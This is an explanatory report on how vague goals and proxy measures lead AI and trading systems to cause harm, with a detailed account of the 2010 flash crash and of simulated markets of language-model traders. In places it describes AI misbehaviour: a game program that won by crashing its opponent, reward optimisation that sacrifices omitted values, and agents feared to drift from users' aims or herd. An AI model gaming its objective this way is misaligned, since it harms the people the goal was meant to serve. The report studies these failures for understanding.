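# How AI Systems with Vague Goals Cause Unintended Harm in Social and Economic Systems

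## Vague goals, proxy measures and feedback loops

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems set prices, rank posts, trade shares, schedule deliveries and help decide where police cars go. People often give these systems vague goals, such as "maximise long-term profit" or "show people meaningful posts". A vague goal leaves out things that the people who set it care about, or leaves the system to interpret it. Most software cannot work on such a phrase directly, so it optimises a proxy measure instead, which is a countable quantity such as the number of comments under a post. Large language models (AI models trained on text that can follow instructions written in ordinary language) can work on the phrase as it stands, but the phrase is still incomplete.

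In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the world, and the changed world becomes its next input. Drivers, shoppers, advertisers and rival programs, for example, change what they do in response to such a system, and their new behaviour becomes part of what it acts on next. Some loops produce a systemic effect, meaning an effect on a whole market, institution or population that nobody can see by examining a single system or user. In an early example, an automated selling program added to a fall in prices during the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Most of the ideas that explain such cases are older than modern AI and come from central banking, sociology and the study of industrial accidents.

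### How a goal becomes a proxy measure

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the translation of a goal into a formula with a robot that has to move a mug. The designers want the mug in another place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. This is the "ideal specification". The formula they can write down rewards distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or a wrong final position. This is the "design specification". The robot's actual behavior in a real kitchen is the "revealed specification". The formula has no term for spilled coffee or a startled cat, so it does not steer the robot away from either.

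The mug is a toy example, but Amazon ran into the same gap with a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, so the tool measured similarity to past hires. Amazon had hired more men than women, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project found this after several months. It is unclear how much Amazon relied on the ratings.

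Some of these omissions are careless, but people who know exactly what they want also leave things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the problem with contracts, which economists have long known to be incomplete because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every contingency costs too much. Designers of AI systems also make mistakes, have limited budgets, and find some valuable things hard to measure. People also ask for what they are short of. Someone who commissions a new ranking for a friendly, varied online forum will ask for more revenue, and will probably not think to mention friendliness and variety, because the forum already has plenty of both.

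In his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described five general causes of unforeseen results. One is ignorance, which can be reasonable because finding things out takes time and people have to act. Another is error, above all the assumption that what worked before will work again. People may also want the intended result so badly that they do not consider others, or their values may commit them to an action whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can fail because people respond to it.

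Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, apply a similar list (ignorance, error and short-term goals) to optimisation by computer. They imagine a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue. The queue gets shorter, but people have fewer chance conversations in it, and collaboration suffers. Economists call such a harm an externality when it falls on people outside the decision, who are easy to miss because they aren't involved in it.

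### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Once people know that a number matters, they start trying to change the number itself. The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell each described this effect in the 1970s, in what are now called Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate measure they could influence more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust were part of the cause, but the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will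 tend to collapse" once it is used for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to one of them, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart meant his law as a joke and had only limited evidence for it. Its serious point is that changing the method of control changes the behaviour of those being controlled, which economists know as the Lucas critique. Goodhart adds, and people often forget, that the authorities also want to report success, so they may tolerate manipulation they can see.

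In an essay from the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a harsher claim, now known as Campbell's law, that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is there to monitor. Campbell (2011), a reprint of that essay, illustrates both effects with police departments whose superiors judged them by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers raised the rate in ways that made justice worse. Some did not record complaints until they had solved them. Others bargained with burglars caught in the act, who could get lighter sentences by confessing to many old burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

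Campbell's other examples show that choosing a different measure helps little. A Soviet nail factory produced the largest nails when planners set its target by weight, and the smallest when they set it by number of items. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, though one comparison comes close to a natural experiment. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate protections against fraud and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently.

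How large is the distortion? Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work it out for prediction formulas whose inputs people can alter at a cost. A simple version goes like this. A lender's formula adds w points to an applicant's score for each unit of some input, and faking m units costs the applicant m²/2 points' worth of effort. The applicant gains wm by faking, does best by choosing m = w, and ends up with a score that is w² too high. Double the weight on that input and the error quadruples. With several inputs the error grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is what ridge regression, a standard statistical method, already penalises. (The match fails if the cost of faking depends on the percentage change and not on the amount.)

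Proxies can still be useful. Schools learn something from tests, as lenders do from credit scores. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe recent attempts to distinguish when optimising a proxy helps the intended goal and when it does harm.

### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person, the principal, who cares about L features of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. The principal gives a machine a reward that depends on only J of the L features, and the machine keeps changing the world in whatever way raises the reward. Even though nobody in the model cheats, the omitted features decline because they use resources that the machine can shift to the rewarded ones.

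If the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can do unlimited harm when pushing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or bad (formally, when for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact). Under this condition, for any level of utility, however poor, full optimisation takes the principal below that level if at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. This holds for every continuous reward that rises with each feature it includes. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete reward exists that the machine can maximise while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

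Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s), roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on that feature. Here s is the amount of the feature, U is utility and C is the function that expresses the resource limit. Compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising as the feature grows, if the features add up separately in both U and C, and if each extra unit of any feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

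In a small example, a system divides 12 units among three goods, a, b and c. True utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm, so going from 1 unit of a good to 2 adds as much utility as going from 5 to 10. The system's reward is only ln a + ln b.

| a | b | c | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
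| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At the start c is plentiful, so leaving it out of the reward seems sensible. Reward and utility both rise from (1, 1, 10) to (4, 4, 4), and a trial that stopped anywhere in that stretch would have looked successful. After that, utility falls while the reward keeps rising to the end of the table. Between the fourth row and the last, the reward gains 0.17 while utility loses 4.43, so early success does not show that a goal is safe.

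Utility collapses only because c can fall almost to zero, where its logarithm approaches minus infinity. If a rule kept c at 3 or above, the system would finish at (4.5, 4.5, 3) with a utility of 4.11, close to the best possible 4.16. Even a rough minimum on the right feature can therefore help a lot, if somebody knows which feature needs it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two repairs work under certain conditions. In the first, the machine holds every omitted feature where it was, so any gain in reward is a real gain. This can leave the machine with nothing to do, as in the example, where holding c at 10 leaves 2 units for a and b, which already have 1 each. In the second, the principal revises the reward at short intervals, each time rewarding the features with the highest sensitivity. In the example, the principal rewards a and b until all three goods are at 4, then switches the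 machine off. The guarantee requires a machine that wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to respond. If the machine may waste resources without limit, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

Combining the two repairs works better. The principal rewards only the most and least sensitive features, holds the rest fixed, and repeats. From (1, 1, 10), this trades a against c to reach (5.5, 1, 5.5), then b against a to reach (3.25, 3.25, 5.5). Utility rises from 2.30 to 3.41 to 4.06 on its way to the optimum. But someone has to know the value of c. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommendation system, one feature the designers omit is the community's well-being, because it is extremely hard to measure.

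### Feedback loops and loop gain

Shoppers and traders act on their own, unlike the 12 units in the example, which move only when the machine moves them. Their reactions can magnify or shrink a small error.

A reinforcing loop adds to a change, while a dampening loop counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room. The loop gain is the further change that one unit of change causes after one turn of the loop. Suppose a share price falls by 1 cent and a trading program responds by selling enough to push it down another 0.3 cents. The gain is 0.3, so the next turn adds 0.09 cents, the one after that adds 0.027, and the whole fall comes to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 cents. If bargain hunters instead pushed the price back up by 0.3 cents for each cent it fell, it would settle about 0.77 cents below where it started.

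If three copies of the selling program run in the same market, each reacting as before, the gain is 0.9 and the total fall is 10 cents. Adding a fourth copy raises the gain to 1.2, so each drop is larger than the last instead of smaller, and the twentieth turn alone lowers the price by about 38 cents. A real market would not keep a constant gain for that long, since sellers run out of shares and buyers turn up. Still, someone who tested only one copy would have measured a total fall of 1.43 cents and missed this danger, calling the program harmless.

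Nokhiz and colleagues argue in general terms that feedback loops can make side effects far larger than they first appear, as when low morale after the water-cooler reform harms a whole company. They call this a negative loop because it does harm. But engineers use "negative feedback" to mean feedback that dampens change, which usually prevents harm, so it is better to avoid the word "negative" here.

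### Complexity and tight coupling

Whether anyone can stop a feedback loop in time depends on the system around it. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) examines how small failures become disasters in nuclear plants, chemical works and ships. He singles out two properties of such systems. Interactive complexity means parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators often cannot see. Tight coupling means the links between parts are so fast or direct that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

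One of Perrow's cases is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place and deeper than it was. The gash happened to be where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, and the heat thinned it. It then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. No one on board could have seen this chain of events while it was forming, although every step is easy to follow afterwards.

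In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method will do, and there is little slack. Substitutes and buffers exist only if a designer thought of them in advance, whereas people in a looser system can improvise. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, applies the distinction to medicine. It says many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because the way these systems are built means that some unexpected combination of failures will eventually occur, even if accidents are rare.

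More safeguards may not help, because they add parts and therefore more ways for parts to interact. Perrow points out that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. Air traffic control, by contrast, became safer as better organisation and technology loosened the coupling and reduced the complexity. Speed is a particular problem when goals are vague. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the reward works only if the world changes slowly between revisions, and a tightly coupled system changes too quickly for that.

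### Faults, misuse and accepted harm

Perrow's subject is accidents, and a *Book Review* on an Ohio University site points out that this excludes harms that happen by design, such as the greenhouse gases and toxic fumes from burning fossil fuels. Similarly, vague goals don't explain all the harm AI does. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm because its designer is malicious or indifferent, or because something else in the system fails.

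Harm from a vague goal differs from harm caused by software faults, misuse or a firm's knowing choice. In a software fault, the program departs from its design, and correcting the code removes the harm. A vague goal can cause harm even when the code has no faults, and a more powerful optimiser makes that harm worse. In misuse, a person wants the harmful result or has an illegitimate aim, and the instruction may be precise. In accepted harm, the firm knows its proxy measure is hurting people and keeps using it because it is profitable.

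Real cases mix these problems. Rudner and Toner mention a noughts-and-crosses program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. The opponent's software had a fault, and the program's goal did not require it to win by playing the game. The Texarkana contractors argued that their agreed goal was higher scores on that one test. Most people still called their conduct a scandal, since the contractors knew what the test was for.

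A case can also change category without any change in the code. Amazon's engineers left something out when they trained the résumé tool on past hires. If the company had learned what the tool did to women's applications and kept relying on it, the harm would have become one that Amazon accepted.

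## A trading program and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, though no news explained either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and closed 348 points down. The program at the centre of this "flash crash" followed one short rule about how fast to sell and did not learn from data, so the effect of a badly chosen proxy measure is unusually easy to trace.

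The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs published joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the sequence of events, in places second by second.

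### Thirteen minutes of selling

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on the contracts if the shares fall. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow down about 2.5%, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

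At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said its managers had decided to reduce the funds' exposure to shares quickly, in case the European crisis spread. Presumably they also wanted a decent price and a market that still worked afterwards, but the program's settings accounted for neither. Its target was 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

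Volume is a reasonable proxy for the number of buyers, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of them, and a seller who takes a fixed share of it can expect not to swamp them. But within the previous year the same company had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

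Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The E-mini's price fell about 3% in those four minutes. The fund's program counted this buying and reselling as volume and sold faster, even though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

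By 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading contracts with one another. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange's computer checks whether a cascade of stop orders (instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level) would move the E-mini's price more than 6 index points up or down. If so, it stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price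 at which trading restarts. On 6 May the price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon began to rise.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, so its average pace rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute to about 6,700. The pause did not slow the program, and prices recovered because buyers came back.

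### How the fall reached individual shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it tracks, they bought E-minis and sold either those shares or SPY, a fund that holds the whole S&P 500. This normally keeps prices in the two markets close together, but on 6 May it pushed SPY down by more than 6% in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27.

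A second crisis began just as the E-mini was recovering. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. The prices might have been data errors, the exchanges might later cancel trades and leave a firm holding half of a position, or there might have been a disaster that the trading desk had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from the market.

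Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors, which sell automatically after a fall. For some shares, the only prices left were stub quotes, unrealistic prices that dealers posted because they were required to always quote something. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to an earlier study quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

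Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% above or below their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, but did not cancel sales made at 50% below the 2:40 price.

### The volume loop

A simple model shows how a program that sells a fixed share of volume can speed itself up. Let V(t) be the number of contracts that everyone trades in minute t. In the next minute the program sells 0.09 V(t). Suppose each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading in that minute, counting the sale itself and every resale, and that all unrelated trading comes to a constant B. Then

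V(t+1) = B + 0.09 m V(t).

The loop gain is 0.09m. If it is below 1, volume settles where V = B + 0.09mV, so V = B/(1 − 0.09m). If m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and each minute adds more trading than the last, so volume never settles.

Kirilenko and colleagues counted an average of 98.67 E-minis traded a second over the previous three days, or about 5,900 a minute. Volume on 6 May was more than double the earlier daily average, so the table sets B at 11,800 a minute.

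| Trades per contract sold (m) | Loop gain | Settled volume | Minutes to sell 75,000 at that volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 B | 64 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.6 B | 45 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 3.6 B | 20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 B | 7 |
| 12 | 1.08 | never settles | – |

The row for m = 8 matches the real 20 minutes, but this is weak evidence that m was 8. With no reselling (m = 1), unrelated trading of about 38,000 contracts a minute would give the same result, and a frightened market might have produced a good part of that. The model also leaves out price, second-to-second changes in reselling, and the fact that the program's pace was still increasing late in the sale. It explains why the selling sped up, but not why the price fell, which happened because there were too few buyers for the contracts on sale.

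The loop runs away once m passes a critical value, which depends on the program's share of volume. At a 20% share, the critical value is 5. If four funds had each run the same program at 9%, their combined share would have been 36% and the critical value about 2.8.

### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted anything. It said that 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, that the market normally absorbs such trades easily, and that the E-mini's price rose during part of the sale. CME Group, which owns the exchange, made a similar case the day after the staff report. It called the orders legitimate, and argued that the program had adapted to the market by limiting its sales to 9% of trading volume and that more than half of the selling took place while prices were rising.

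The regulators' figures support the last point, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the low. But this does not show that the first 35,000 were harmless. In the 13 minutes before the pause, "fundamental" sellers (those changing their long-term position, as the fund was) sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's sales alone were larger than the gap of about 30,000. Comparing the order with a full day's volume is also misleading, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. If most trading is resale, a program that sells more whenever trading rises is adapting to the wrong quantity.

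High-frequency traders also had defenders and critics. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side. The high-frequency traders in their study were the 16 busiest accounts among those that traded all day without holding large positions. They found little sign that the usual relationship between these accounts' holdings and price changes broke down during the crash. The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had kept buying.

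This shows that the programs did nothing unusual, but it does not clear them of blame. Part of their ordinary pattern was to trade just ahead of price moves. On the three earlier days, they initiated about 34% of the selling at the best available bid (the highest price any buyer was offering), but about 55% of the selling in the last 100 contracts before that bid dropped. Their sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a further steep fall. The study does not establish cause, since holdings and prices affect each other. Still, it suggests that anyone watching these programs on a normal day would have seen much the same behaviour as in the crash.

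Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three price levels away from the best offer, and moved them with the market so that they would hardly ever trade. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In a related civil case, described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on 6 May. His orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. The program changed them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded.

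Aldrich and colleagues judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, so any effect had to come through what other traders had already done. The researchers examined the visible order book, the list of offers to buy and sell, at intervals of a thousandth of a second. They found little or no relationship between imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders were, and later price movements. They could not rule out that some other program was reading those distant orders and withdrew because of them. Sarao's admission establishes his legal responsibility, but not how far he moved the price. Whatever his effect on the price, his part was misuse, because he wanted to mislead other traders.

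Aldrich and colleagues also suggest that the five-second pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as the crash developed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the late trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

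Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*. They present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between futures and shares broke down, which left the fund dependent on whoever was buying E-minis. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the same work estimates that the fund itself also lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading as it did, or about 2% to 6% of the value of the order.

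The day after the staff report appeared, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and he also blamed nervous markets and the links between them (Chilton, 2010). That seems right, but it doesn't mean that every suspect mattered equally. The evidence that the fund's sale triggered the crash is considerably better than the evidence against Sarao, and the sale did so much damage because the market was already short of buyers.

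### Price bands and trading halts

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the first required a 10% fall in the Dow, and prices began to recover just before that point. Exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in individual shares. In June the SEC approved a trial that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10% within five minutes.

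A more precise rule, called limit up-limit down, began to replace the trial in April 2013. It forbids trades outside a moving price band, which for large companies is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. The band makes a one-cent trade in Accenture impossible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The market-wide rule also changed, and now stops all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

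Both rules have since had serious tests. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5%, too little to halt the whole market. But the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs could not work out what a fund was worth while some of its shares were halted or had not opened, so they held back from trading, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The bands had prevented penny trades, but they had also interrupted the arbitrage that keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. The exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen.

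The market-wide breaker worked better in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the US. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, its first use since 1997. Trading resumed in reasonable order each time, and the market never fell to the second threshold. The halts did not stop prices from falling, and the S&P 500 finished 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March. Investors had a real reason to sell that month, which a pause could not remove. A pause is much better suited to a fall like that of 2010, which had no such reason.

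China had a worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it reached the 7% threshold within about two minutes of the restart, and the whole day's trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

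The thresholds were too close together. Once trading resumed at 5% down, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to sell at once. Chinese officials called this a "magnet effect". The breaker had become part of a reinforcing loop, in which a fall made closure more likely and the prospect of closure caused more selling. The American rule has a six-point gap between its first two thresholds, and its first halt comes after a larger fall. This probably helps, though the two markets differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

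### Checks on orders and programs

Halts act after prices have moved. Other rules are meant to catch a bad order or program earlier. In November 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. These checks are useful against a typing error or a runaway program, but they would probably have let the fund's sale through. The order was intentional, the company could afford it, and the program sent it to the market in small pieces. Whether it would do harm depended on what other traders were doing, which a broker cannot see by checking its own customer's orders.

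Rules on testing have a similar gap. Since January 2018, European Union law has required trading firms to test their algorithms before use and to keep a switch that cancels all their orders at once (researchers now propose such a switch for AI traders too). Firms must also run a yearly stress test at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test shows whether a program can cope with heavy volume, but not whether the program helps create that volume. To find the loop of 6 May, a test would need simulated traders who resell what the program sells. The CFTC proposed testing duties for US futures traders in 2015, then dropped the plan in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

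### Knight Capital

Pre-trade checks are better suited to cases like that of Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which had been unused since 2003 but was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived that morning, that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

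The SEC later found that 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which switched on the old function there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight did not treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

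Knight's loss came from a software fault, not a vague goal. Installing the software correctly on the eighth server would have prevented it, whereas the fund's program in 2010 followed its settings exactly. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule, partly because the firm had no automatic limit linking its total position to the capital it could afford to lose. Such a limit could have stopped Knight early in the 45 minutes. It would not have stopped the fund, because the fund was selling futures to protect shares it already owned.

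## Language models as traders in simulated markets

The program behind the flash crash followed a rule that people had written out in full. A large language model can trade on a much vaguer instruction, such as "earn a good return without taking too much risk", and work out the details itself. An AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each one) could use such a model to read the news, decide what to trade and place orders all day. Central banks fear that if many firms build agents on the same few models, the agents will reach the same conclusion at the same time and herd, meaning that they all make the same trade at once. If they all sell, they can run out of buyers, as sellers nearly did in May 2010.

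### What central banks fear

In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. She thought this more likely if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react alike to new information. A shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt markets broadly. His concern went partly beyond those raised in a Federal Reserve survey. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the survey's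 contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, citing cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a possible fall in AI earnings.

Barr also worried about bank deposits. Banks lend out much of the money they take in, so no bank can repay all its depositors at once. An agent that looks for better interest rates or signs of trouble could move a customer's savings automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. A saver who tells an agent to "keep my money safe and get the best rate" has given it a vague goal that leaves out the bank's need for time, which the saver has no particular reason to consider. A single agent acting on that goal does no harm, but there would be a bank run if a million of them reacted to the same rumour.

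Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought technical hurdles and depositors' inertia would prevent AI agents from causing bank runs for now. The technical hurdles seem the better argument, since the appeal of such an agent is that it acts when its owner wouldn't bother to.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, was more concerned with faults and attacks when it met on 19 November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that AI agents, whether they act alone or in groups, are more likely to depart from their users' objectives as they take on complex tasks with little human involvement. It adds that firms increasingly depend on the same technology providers, so one failure can affect many of them at once.

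### How far firms use AI agents to trade

Firms do not yet hand much trading to these agents. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The human traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value relationships. But in the same week, The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* (2026) reported a bond transaction that it calls the first of its kind.

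Since there is so little real trading to study, most of the evidence on herding comes from simulations.

### How to build a simulated market

A simulated market lets researchers test a system before its general release. They choose the traders, give them instructions and decide how orders change the price. Then they disturb the market and measure what happens.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a simple design with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. In each round a language model receives the current price, a short price history, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of what the asset is worth. It replies with a decision to buy, sell or hold, and a whole number of units. "Noise traders" place random orders that have nothing to do with value. A market maker (a dealer who always offers both to buy and to sell) fills every order,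 and the price then changes by

δ × (units bought − units sold) / N,

where N is the number of traders and δ is larger in a thin market, in which a given order moves the price further.

A more realistic simulator has an order book, so each sale needs a matching offer from a particular buyer, and those offers can run out. This matters to anyone worried about another flash crash, because a simulator with a market maker who never leaves can't run short of buyers.

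The agents' instructions also affect how they trade. If every agent gets the same prompt, some of the similarity in their trading comes from the prompt and would appear with any model. An agent told only to maximise profit may buy when the price falls, while one told to avoid large losses may sell. A careful test therefore varies the wording of the prompt as well as the model.

Shocks can be sudden changes in what the asset is worth, false news, or a replay of a past crisis. Ross and colleagues raised the asset's true value from 100 to 120 a third of the way through the simulation and cut it to 90 two thirds of the way through.

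Herding is hard to measure because traders may all buy an underpriced asset for sensible reasons, without copying one another. Ross and colleagues subtract the part of each order that mispricing explains, then check whether the remainders are correlated across models. Other experiments measure how often a trader ignores its own information to copy the crowd. Researchers also track market outcomes, such as the gap between price and value, price volatility and the size of the worst price falls.

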